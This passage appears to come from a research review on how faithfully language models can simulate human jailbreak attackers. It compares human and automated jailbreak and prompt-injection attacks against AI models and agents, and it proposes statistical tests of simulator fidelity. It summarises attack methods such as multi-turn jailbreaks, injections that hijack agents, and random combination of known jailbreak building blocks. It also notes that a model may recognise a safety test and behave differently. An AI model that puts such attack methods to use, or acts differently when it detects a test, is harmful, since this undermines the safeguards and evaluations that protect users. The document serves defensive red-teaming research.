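Across ten tasks, DITTO's average score rose from 0.533 before training to 0.726, a gain of 36%. It outscored GPT-5.4 on six of them. On a test of writing a user's next message, it scored 0.930 against GPT-5.4's 0.575. Ordinary training with scores alone raised the average to 0.678, so about a quarter of the total gain came from the written criticism.

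Some of these gains may reflect skill more than likeness to people. In one negotiation, the judge criticised the simulated seller for not finding a way to reach its minimum price. After further training, the seller's goal score in the same scenario rose from 1 to 3, but its believability score stayed at 7. GPT-5-nano provided the criticism and also judged most of the tests that needed a judge, so DITTO may partly have learned to produce responses that GPT-5-nano scores highly.

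Another of the ten tasks tests whether the model can predict human error, specifically which wrong answer a student with a particular misconception would choose. DITTO scored 0.56, up from 0.46 before training but no better than GPT-5.4 (0.57) or the version trained on scores alone (0.58). This task may be the most relevant of the ten to simulating attackers, because most of what real attackers try doesn't work. None of the tasks involved attacking an AI system.

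Researchers could use the same method on attackers if they had enough complete human trajectories, including failed ones, to train on some and test on the rest.

### From customers to attackers

The games provide direct evidence of how models and people learn in a contest, but they apply to jailbreaking only by analogy. A rock-paper-scissors player has three moves and gets a clear result every round, while an attacker has to invent the next prompt and may not know why the last one failed. The customer and privacy studies are even less like jailbreaking, because the people in them weren't trying to defeat anything.

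Most of the detailed findings also come from models that have since been replaced. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and the 2026 rock-paper-scissors study used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models may be even quicker than people at finding an opponent's habits. In the customer study, newer versions weren't consistently more or less humanlike than older ones. The overall score rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October and November 2026, the studies of UserLM-2.0 and of users who push back still found differences between simulated and real users.

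A newer model might also be better at noticing that it is in an experiment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, point out that researchers usually keep human participants unaware of a study's exact purpose, while a language model may infer it and change its behaviour. A simulated attacker that recognised a safety test might act differently.

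A model that can't imitate a customer may also have trouble imitating an attacker, since both tasks consist of writing a person's next message from a goal and the conversation so far. If training as an assistant makes a model too patient and too articulate as a customer, some of that may remain when it plays an attacker.

Behavior that makes a simulated customer unrealistic could still be realistic in a simulated attacker. GPT-4o changed approach more often than real customers did, but the students who attacked Minerva-7B also started over often. Long, detailed messages are unusual for customers but were common among the jailbreaks that people shared in 2023. A customer may complain because the company owes them a refund, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak expects to be refused and may stay polite as a tactic. The customer study is a good reason to check how often a simulated attacker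 switches tactics, but it doesn't show whether a developer should raise or lower that rate.

The lack of variety seems more likely to carry over. It appeared in the inspection game, in the answers about shredding documents and in the customers' writing style, so it doesn't seem to depend on one kind of task. Human attackers vary widely, as the few very persistent people in Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed. A developer who runs one model a thousand times to represent a thousand attackers will probably get too few who stop after a couple of refusals and too few who are still trying weeks later.

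## Human and automated attacks on the same targets

Since 2024, a few research teams have compared people and programs attacking the same AI systems. People did much better in the earliest studies, but later results are mixed, and which group does better often depends on how the researchers measured success.

### Experts against six programs

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red-teamers working for Scale AI with six automated attacks. Each side tried to get harmful answers to 240 requests. The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that other researchers had trained in different ways to resist jailbreaks.

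| Defence | People | Six programs combined | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (changes the model's internal representations) | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT (adversarial training on internal states) | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA (extra training on the model's outputs) | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |

The combined figure counts a request as broken if any of the six programs succeeded, so people beat all six combined. But people had the important advantage of being able to spread an attack over a conversation, while the programs mostly put everything into one message. The human jailbreaks that the team released average more than five messages each. The study therefore compares different types of attack as well as different attackers. Li and colleagues left out the automated attack most similar to the human ones because its code wasn't yet available.

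Up to three people could work on a request, each for at most 30 minutes and without seeing the others' attempts. The programs ran on their default settings, but two of them could read the target model's internal values, which the people could not.

Requests involving harassment or bullying were also harder for the programs than for people. A fourth defence, CYGNET, had resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests, yet people broke it on 70.4% of requests, more often than they broke RR. Li and colleagues warn against assuming that the pattern of automated successes matches the human pattern.

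### A crowd against one search

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran a similar comparison of human and automated prompt injections against AI agents. More than 500 people entered an online competition, which offered $14,600 to the seven top scorers and $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The automated method used a language model to vary a population of earlier attacks and could send up to 800 queries per scenario.

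People and the program both attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 20 (69%). The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among the program's attacks.

However, a crowd gets many chances at each scenario, while the program had a single run. If each of 100 people had a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.4%. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped the program considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

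Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. This comparison is still uneven, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. People also had a harder job, because to score in the competition, an attack had to leave the agent's legitimate task intact and be as short as possible, while the program only had to make the agent carry out the harmful action.

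### People who write scripts

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated attacks did better than manual ones. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a public practice platform run by the security company Dreadnode. The platform's 30 language-model challenges include getting a protected model to reveal a secret. Users can type into a chat window or write a script that sends prompts automatically.

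People who used a script at least some of the time solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for people who only typed. Those who used only scripts solved 76.9%, and those who combined scripts with typing solved 63.1%.

"Automated" here means a person with a script. People who write scripts are probably more skilled and determined than those who don't, so the difference may come from the people as much as from the method. The labelling also biases the comparison towards scripts, because the researchers initially labelled any session of ten or fewer attempts as manual. Someone who sent three prompts and gave up would usually count as a manual failure.

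Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't write scripts for puzzles they can solve by hand in five minutes, so they tended to use scripts on the harder puzzles.

On two challenges, the published results show 20 solutions with scripts and none by hand. But only about 21 people had tried those two by hand, and elsewhere the paper seems to give a manual solving time for one of them. On another challenge, seven people succeeded by hand and nobody did with a script, but only about two people had tried a script. These results are weak evidence that either method finds weaknesses the other can't.

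### Seven experts and two programs

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. It tests a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before an AI agent reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in pictures. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking agents that handled banking tasks, which cost about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model, with or without the defence.

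Two programs also attacked the same targets. One used reinforcement learning to write short endings for a fixed attack, and the other was a language-model agent that wrote whole attacks and revised them after seeing the results. The researchers then pooled all the attacks and tried them on every model. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attack worked on the undefended agents.

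| Target model | Human attacks only | Human and automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Against GPT-5.4 mini, the programs broke 15 cases that the experts had missed. (This assumes 42 cases. The paper gives 45 for the pooled results, but the percentages for these four models only fit 42.) Against the other three models, the programs broke no cases that the experts had missed. However, on two of those models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the researchers only replayed automated attacks developed on other models, while the experts had attacked both directly. The pooled figures also don't show how many of the experts' successes the programs would have found too.

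A program's limitations can lead it to weaknesses that people miss. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a live computer network of an agent called ARTEMIS, which worked from the command line and had trouble with graphical interfaces. It found a weakness in an old server that none of the professionals found. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern web browsers wouldn't load its page, but ARTEMIS didn't need a browser.

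### Attempts, hours and dollars

Human attackers vary widely in skill. Nasr and colleagues consider the average competitor a poor benchmark, because open competitions attract beginners and people who repeatedly submit attacks with little thought. On Crucible, 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. The Scale AI study and the 2026 study used experienced professionals.

People and programs often receive different instructions too. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red-teamers tend to be long, focus on a particular field and draw on the participants' expertise, while instructions for automated attackers more often describe harm in general. If a person finds a subtle medical error that a program misses, this may be because only the person was told to look for one.

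When a person and a program attack the same goals, the choice of unit also complicates the comparison, because an attempt takes far more effort for a person than for a program.

| | Person | Program | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 | 20,000 | |
| Hours | 4 | 5 | |
| Total cost | $400 | $2,000 | |
| Successful attempts | 4 | 10 | |
| Success per attempt | 10% | 0.05% | Person |
| Successes per hour | 1 | 2 | Program |
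| Cost per success | $100 | $200 | Person |
| Goals achieved | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Neither |

If the program became three-quarters cheaper to run, each of its successes would cost $50 and it would lead on cost as well, even though neither attacker had changed its behaviour. A researcher who reported only the share of goals achieved would call the two attackers equal.

The Crucible data contain a real reversal of this kind. People using scripts solved a larger share of challenges, but they needed roughly 260 attempts per solution, compared with 50 for people who only typed. Manual sessions averaged 8.0 attempts, so the 18,944 manual sessions account for about 151,600 attempts, which leaves about 62,700 for the automated sessions. People who only typed solved a challenge about 2,990 times, and people who used scripts did so about 240 times. The estimate is rough, partly because the paper's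 average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't be right for all 868 of them, since it would imply more attempts than the whole dataset contains.

Success per attempt can be misleading even when all the attackers are people. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people attacking Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9.3% of submissions when it had no defence and in 23.8% when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. The filter probably didn't help them. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or people applied what they had learned from one to the other.

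Average times have a similar weakness when they leave out failures. In a separate test at Scale AI, red-teamers tried to recover dangerous biological knowledge that researchers had tried to remove from a model. The red-teamers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six programs combined. The average successful submission took 20.5 minutes, but the team spent 240 hours in total, or nearly 11 hours for each answer recovered.

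Costs depend just as much on what researchers include. In the 2026 study, the experts' work cost about $52 and took about 22 minutes per successful strategy. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports an average of no more than $0.10 per successful attack for a program that tests AI agents. The second figure is about 500 times lower, but it covers only generating the attacks, and the targets were different.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. More data wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the two numbers measure different things.

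### A price for each jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, compares targets by the estimated cost to an attacker of finding a "universal" jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers assembled 67 building blocks, mostly from publicly known jailbreaks, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. One experienced red-teamer also made 500 combinations by hand. The researchers tried both sets on four leading models in mid-2026.

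| Target model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

A cost estimate is still informative when every attack fails. If 1,000 attempts all fail, a high success rate is very unlikely, so the researchers can put a lower limit on the cost of further searching.

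The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to yield a universal jailbreak for Grok, and about 26 times as likely for Gemini. Whether the expert was also cheaper depends on wages. Very roughly, at $58 per success and a success rate of 6.3%, testing one combination costs about $3.70. At the expert's success rate of 77%, testing would cost about $5 per success, a saving of $53. That saving would pay for 23 minutes of the expert's time at about $139 an hour, the cost in the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues.

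The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch announcement, says they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. The announcement also says $58 is enough for an attack on Grok that works in every field tested, but the technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one field.

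The figures also do not measure how attackers learn during an attack. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's responses because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. The red-teamer chose combinations based on past experience of what tends to work, so their advantage came from what they had learned before the test.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

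Comparisons between people and programs can become outdated quickly as models improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using four automated methods that imitate human red-teaming. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that their refusals wouldn't affect the results. More capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

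Writing a for the attacker's score and t for the target's, both between 0 and 1, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

In the typical trend across targets, the attack success rate S within 25 attempts follows

ln(S / (1 − S)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues forecast how well human red-teamers will do by assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the test. The formula then gives the following predictions.

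| Target's score | Capability gap δ | Predicted success for a human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.69 | 89% |
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

The study had no human participants, so its forecast treats a person as a language model with a certain test score. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people carry a newly found exploit from one goal to another, which the four methods don't do. Human capability also isn't fixed, because attackers can now work with language models.

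Other evidence suggests that a company's investment in safeguards matters more than its model's capability. Davies reports only a weak link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks in the UK AI Security Institute's work (R² = 0.097) and credits engineering effort instead. Testers needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, a difference that a model's general ability can't explain. The leaderboard also supports this, since the cost of breaking four leading models from the same period varied more than a hundredfold.

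Panfilov and colleagues also found exceptions. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. General capability may therefore predict resistance well for models with ordinary safety training, but poorly for commercial products with several layers of protection.

Either explanation limits how far the older results apply. The large human lead in 2024 came from tests on a small model with experimental defences, which compared people with automated attackers that ran on models of that time. It is weak evidence of whether people would beat a current automated attacker on a current chatbot.

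### Equal success and different behaviour

Even if researchers settled on a fair unit, a matching success rate wouldn't show that a program attacks the way people do. In FAR.AI's tests, the random attacks and the expert's attacks tended to succeed most often against the same combinations of model and field, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across ten combinations. But the expert relied heavily on a few effective building blocks, while the random attacks included many blocks that had little effect or made an attack less likely to work.

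The studies differ in how much they recorded about the order of attempts.

| Study | Information about the order of attempts |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The messages within successful human conversations, but not the failed conversations |
| Nasr and colleagues | The number of queries before the first success |
| Mulla and colleagues | The time, text and result of every attempt |
| Zhang and colleagues | The attacks people submitted, with no data on the individuals who wrote them |
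| Timm and colleagues | None, because both sets of attacks were fixed in advance |

Crucible has the most useful record. In one automated session, a script failed 613 times before it succeeded, and Mulla and colleagues think that a person working by hand would have dropped the approach after a few dozen failures. In a manual session on another challenge, someone succeeded on the twelfth attempt. Manual sessions also contain irregular pauses, apparently while people thought about the last response, whereas scripts send prompts at a steady pace. Some people alternated between manual and automated attacks, typing prompts until they had a promising idea and then writing a script to try variations on it.

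These examples suggest that manual attackers and scripts persist for very different lengths of time, but the paper gives no figures for how often either changed tactics after a failure. Dreadnode's logs should be detailed enough to count these changes.

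## Tests that would show a simulated attacker is faithful

No simulator will match a group of people exactly, because no two groups of people match exactly. A fidelity test needs a human noise ceiling, which is the difference between two random halves of the human data. Researchers can repeat the split many times, measure the gap each time, and fail a simulator if its gap from people is larger than 95% of the gaps between halves. They should split by person, not by attempt, because one person's attempts resemble each other. They should keep all the samples the same size, because small samples differ more by chance.

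These seven tests cover different parts of an attacker's behaviour.

| Test | Statistic | Human data needed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of tactics | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Labelled attempts, including failed ones | Role-play makes up 70% of simulated attempts and 50% of human ones |
| Switching | Chance of a new tactic after k failures in a row | Each person's attempts, in order | Past failures make no difference |
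| Success and quitting | Chance of each at every attempt | Trajectories that show why each one ended | Nobody quits before the budget runs out |
| Individual differences | Variation between people beyond chance | Many attempts per person | A thousand runs behave like one person |
| Spread of techniques | Delays, one-time sharers, concentration | Dated posts and a record of who saw them | Everyone learns every technique at once |
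| Response to a patch or ban | Change compared with an unaffected group | Attacks before and after, with and without the change | People switch far more, the simulator barely does |
| Use for decisions | Kendall's τ | People's results against the same defences | The simulator picks a different best defence |

A small human sample makes the 95% rule too lenient. If the two halves of a 20-person sample differ widely, almost any simulator will pass. Researchers can guard against this by breaking a simulator on purpose, for instance by removing its ability to quit, and checking that it then fails the tests.

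Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, did this with simulated users of AI agents, planting ten faults such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Four earlier sets of measures each detected at most six. The team's own set detected all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults, which gave its set an advantage. Within that set, the comparisons of whole populations still missed simulated users who stopped too early. The unaltered simulator wrote more messages than real users did, so cutting its sessions short made them look more human.

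### The mix of tactics

Let P(c) be the share of human attempts that use tactic c, and Q(c) the simulator's share. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS = ½ Σ P(c) log₂(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂(Q(c)/M(c))

The divergence is 0 when the two mixes of tactics are identical and 1 when they have no tactic in common. If people use role-play, persuasion and obfuscation in 50%, 30% and 20% of attempts, and the simulator uses them in 70%, 20% and 10%, the divergence is 0.032.

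Whether a difference of 0.032 counts as a failure depends on the number of attempts sampled. Two samples of n independent attempts from the same K tactics will differ by roughly (K − 1)/(4n ln 2) by chance. With three tactics and 20 attempts per sample, that is 0.036, so the simulator would pass, but at 500 attempts per sample it drops to 0.001 and the simulator would clearly fail. With 27 tactics, the chance difference at 500 attempts per sample would be 0.019, so a longer list of tactics needs more data.

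Security researchers have rarely run even this test. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which has language models imitate documented hacking groups, notes that earlier language-model penetration testers were not given a group to imitate, so nobody had measured how closely they matched one.

### A gap measured across 24 simulators

The most thorough use of this statistic so far concerns ordinary chatbot users. Mehri and colleagues extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat. They gave these goals to 24 simulators, which held their own conversations with an AI assistant.

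The researchers had a language model describe each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, reacted to answers and gave background. Comparing the wording directly would have been misleading, because a simulated user with the same goal as a real one will use many of the same words. Another model turned the descriptions into lists of numbers, and an algorithm sorted these into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. The researchers then compared the share of real users in each cluster with the share of simulated users. To check the clusters, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster. People picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

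For a noise ceiling, the researchers matched each real conversation with one that a different person had held about a similar goal.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion (trained to simulate people) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B (trained to simulate people) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
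| Qwen3.5-2B (among the weakest) | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, the best simulator was about nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other, and on writing, about 20 times as far. UserLM-8B's lead on writing is doubtful because its training data overlapped with the test. Simulators missed terse, businesslike users and produced too many friendly, grateful ones. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, but mixing simulators sometimes helped. Randomly choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding gap to 0.226.

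Part of the gap may come from the assistants rather than the simulators. The real users talked to ChatGPT models and the simulated ones talked to a Qwen model, so they were reacting to different answers. A test of simulated attackers should give human and simulated attackers the same target.

Results from one setting may also not hold in another. HumanLM-opinion was among the simulators closest to people on coding, but it scored 46.9 out of 100 in the customer-service study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, where the best scored 76.0.

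### The order of attempts

A simulator can match people's mix of tactics exactly and still behave quite differently. Suppose people and the simulator each use two tactics, A and B, half the time, but people repeat their previous tactic with probability 0.8 and the simulator with probability 0.5. If r is the chance of repeating, a run of one tactic lasts 1/(1 − r) attempts on average, and the share of runs that reach k attempts is r^(k−1).

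| | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that use tactic A | 50% | 50% |
| Average length of a run | 5 attempts | 2 attempts |
| Runs that reach three attempts | 64% | 25% |
| Attackers with a run of three in their first five attempts | 90% | 50% |

Suppose a safeguard suspends any account that uses the same tactic three times in a row. It would catch 90% of these people within five attempts, but a developer who tested it on the simulator would expect it to catch only half, and might reject a safeguard that works.

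The divergence between the two mixes of tactics is 0. If researchers instead count pairs of consecutive attempts (A then A, A then B, and so on), the divergence rises to 0.073, which shows that the tactics are ordered differently.

People's tendency to switch probably also depends on how often they have just failed. Researchers can estimate this as

s(k) = switches after k failures in a row with one tactic / all further attempts after k such failures

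The resulting curve can fall even if no individual becomes less likely to switch. Suppose half of all people switch after 20% of failures and the other half after 60%, however often they have failed. Among people still using their first tactic, s(1) is 40%, s(2) is 33% and s(3) is 28%, because frequent switchers leave this group sooner. A simulator in which every attacker becomes less likely to switch with each failure could match this curve for the wrong reason, so researchers should also fit a separate switching rate for each person.

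### Success and quitting

Each attempt can end in success, in the attacker giving up, or in another try. Statisticians describe such processes with a hazard, the chance that something happens at a given step if it hasn't happened yet. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies hazards to conversations in which a user presses a model until it abandons a correct answer. For attackers, researchers need one hazard for success, h(t), and another for quitting, g(t). The share of attackers still trying after attempt t is then

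S(t) = (1 − h(1) − g(1)) × (1 − h(2) − g(2)) × … × (1 − h(t) − g(t))

Suppose people and a simulator both succeed on 2% of attempts, but people have a 10% chance of quitting after each failure, while the simulator keeps trying until it succeeds or reaches 50 attempts. About 17% of people would eventually succeed, compared with 64% of simulated attackers. The simulator would match people's success rate per attempt but overestimate the number of successful attackers by a factor of nearly four.

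The hazards also depend on the goal. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how soon AI agents first give in to harmful requests. It lets each request have its own baseline hazard, then estimates how much a factor such as language multiplies that hazard. The same method could compare people with a simulator without confusing persistence with a choice of easier goals.

A rising number of successes doesn't prove that an attacker is learning, because repeating the same prompt can also produce more successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of a set of unchanged requests. The success rate reached 50% under the stricter of two judging methods and 100% under the looser one, which searched for keywords. A test of learning therefore needs a comparison attacker that resends the same prompt. Human and simulated attackers also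 need the same judge and the same number of attempts.

### Differences between individuals

If 100 people each have 20 chances to switch and all have the same 40% chance of switching each time, their observed rates will still vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.012. Suppose the simulator matches people's average rate, but the observed variance is 0.060 for people and 0.013 for the simulator. After subtracting the chance variance, the underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points for people and only about 3 for the simulated attackers, so the simulator would fail.

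A harder test is whether a simulation of a particular person predicts what that person does. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people to compare four chatbots, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. The simulated scores for the four chatbots correlated closely with the human averages (r = 0.98).

For individuals, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-4o's rankings agreed only weakly with each person's, with a τ of 0.22 when it judged existing conversations and 0.11 when it also held the conversations. People's agreement with themselves was 0.57, so even a perfect simulator would not be expected to score 1.

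The simulated users also changed how the chatbots behaved. Flattery from real users tended to produce more flattery in the chatbot's next message, while flattery from simulated users produced less. Similarly, a simulated attacker with unusually polished wording might get different refusals than people do, and then learn from those refusals.

Individual differences may also fade over time. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) describes earlier research in which simulations of long digital records drifted towards an upbeat "average person". Attacker simulations that cover several weeks should therefore pass the test in the last week as well as the first.

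### The spread of techniques

A simulated community of attackers should reproduce how long techniques take to spread, how many people share only once, and how much of the sharing comes from a few people. The forum records from 2023 provide figures for all three. A simulation that puts every success straight into a common library would match none of them.

To show who learned from whom, researchers need to know who saw a post, and ideally to decide at random who sees it. Dates alone aren't enough, because two people may have the same idea independently. Researchers also need many separate communities. A thousand people on one forum provide only one history of how a technique spread, and a different early post might have led to a different history.

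### After a patch or a ban

To measure the effect of a patch, researchers can compare attackers who face it with others who don't. If s is the rate of switching,

effect = (s after − s before, with the patch) − (s after − s before, without it)

Suppose switching rises from 30% to 55% among people who face the patch and from 30% to 35% among the rest. The patch has raised switching by 20 percentage points. If the simulator's rates rise from 30% to 38% with the patch and from 30% to 33% without it, the simulator predicts an effect of 5 points. The same calculation works for quitting, or for how many banned users return.

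The simulator's developers should publish their forecast before anyone collects the human data. Otherwise, they could adjust the instructions until the simulator's behavior matched the data, and the match would be little evidence that the simulator would respond to the next patch as people do.

### Simple rules to beat

A simulator should also do better than methods that need much less computation. The minimum comparison is a rule that repeats the last tactic with one fixed probability, estimated from human data. Other comparisons are an attacker that picks tactics at random, each as often as people use it, and the learning models that researchers have fitted to security games.

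Researchers can score each of these by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what people actually did next. In the example with two tactics, a rule that repeats with probability 0.8 scores

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

The simulator gives each option a probability of 0.5 at every choice, so it scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, which is worse than a rule with a single parameter. The simulator may still be useful for writing prompts, but a developer should use the simple rule to decide when to switch.

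Each candidate must also generate whole trajectories by itself, since accurate single predictions aren't enough.

### Whether it leads to the right decision

A developer may care less about individual attackers than about which defence to use. To test this, people and the simulator attack the same defences, and researchers compare the two rankings. If the rankings agree on the order of C pairs of defences and disagree on D pairs, with no ties,

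τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Five defences make ten pairs, and if the rankings disagree on two of those pairs, τ is 0.6. Researchers should also report which pairs these are, since a mistake about the two best defences changes the decision, while one about the two worst may not matter. A high τ doesn't mean the success rates are right. A simulator that succeeds 5%, 4% and 3% of the time ranks three defences correctly even if people succeed 50%, 40% and 30% of the time.

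τ is very uncertain when there are few defences to rank. Two unrelated rankings of four defences have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing completely. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a τ of 0.66 between a simulator's ranking of 12 search systems and an official ranking, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.90. For the six systems closest in quality, τ was 0.33 on one year's data and 0.87 on the next year's.

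Simulators can also be biased towards related models. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle people's emotions, two language models played the users, and each scored its own model higher. A simulator built on one company's model might also misjudge defences that use that model, so researchers should check the ranking of defences with a simulator built on another company's model.

A simulator that behaves more like people does not necessarily rank systems more accurately. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared simulated users of search engines. On one collection of real searches, a rule that clicked on results purely by their position was harder to tell from people than a simulator styled after a language model. Yet the rule ranked ten search systems no better than chance (τ = −0.07), while the other simulator ranked them almost perfectly (τ = 0.96). Across 48 comparisons, how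 easily a classifier could spot a simulator had almost no correlation with how well the simulator ranked systems (r = 0.09).

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tested six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator with the best overall fidelity score ranked nine agents with a τ of 0.44 against real users' ranking. Another, taken from *SimulatorArena* (2025), had a lower fidelity score but reached 0.67. Of the 36 possible pairs of agents, the second simulator ordered only four more as real users did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

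Researchers can also judge a simulator by how well an assistant trained against it works with real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the assistants on writing tasks. People preferred the copy trained against a model told to play a user over the original assistant 51% of the time, which was not a detectable difference. The figure rose to 58% for the copy trained against a model fine-tuned on real users' messages.

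The first assistant had apparently learned behavior that worked best with its own simulator. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one, while the second assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5. Testing against an unfamiliar simulator was therefore an easy way to detect a weakness that tests with people later confirmed.

A developer could train one version of a safeguard against each simulated attacker, then measure how often people break each version. The results would be good evidence of an attacker's usefulness but weaker evidence of its fidelity, because the best safeguard might come from training against an attacker stronger than any person.

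Human tests on this scale are expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of both easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

### What could spoil the tests

The jailbreak histories of 2023 are public, so a current model may have been trained on them. If researchers show it a blocked DAN prompt and ask what people did next, it could recall the next version instead of predicting it. Wang, Wu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 reproduced hidden answer options from a well-known benchmark 57% of the time. Tests of a simulated attacker therefore need human data from after the model's training cutoff, and the simulator must not be able to find that data on the web. A published test set will work only until developers train new models on it.

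Later data are also a harder test, because the simulator's training data may not cover what has changed. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people talked about recent events that were missing from GPT-4o's training data, which the simulated users never did. A developer forecasting next month's attacks faces the same problem, so a drop in performance after the cutoff is a realistic result.

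Several learning rules can fit the same record of attempts. For example, a bandit algorithm and a model with fading memory could both predict that someone who fails with role-play and then with obfuscation will return to role-play. Researchers could separate the two by making some people wait a day before their next attempt, which should affect the choice only if memories fade. Before collecting data, researchers should also generate artificial records from each rule and check that their analysis can identify which rule produced each record.

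Labelling errors can look like switches between tactics. If a classifier choosing between two tactics is wrong 10% of the time, people who repeat a tactic with probability 0.8 will appear to repeat it with probability 0.69. Using the same classifier for people and the simulator helps only if it makes the same mistakes on both, so humans should check samples of each.

Selection is harder to correct. Statistical weights can make a sample with too few beginners look more like the population, but they can't make up for a sample with no criminals.

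The best evidence would come from companies' private logs, which record real attackers returning, switching and giving up. But the logs contain conversations from people who never agreed to take part in research, and publishing successful trajectories would show attackers how to succeed. A company could avoid much of this by running the tests itself and publishing only aggregate figures, such as how often attackers switch after one failure, two failures and so on, with small groups left out. Outside researchers could send the company their simulators without seeing the logs, but they would have to trust the company's calculations or an auditor's.

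### When fidelity doesn't matter

Tests of faithfulness are unnecessary when the aim is to find and fix holes, because a hole is real whoever finds it. They are also unnecessary when a developer can plan for an attacker much stronger than any real one. Brainstorming doesn't need precise fidelity either. Li and colleagues, who tested simulations of people's security choices, think simulated people need only be believable to suggest possible problems, whereas estimating how many people will do something requires accuracy that current methods don't reliably provide.

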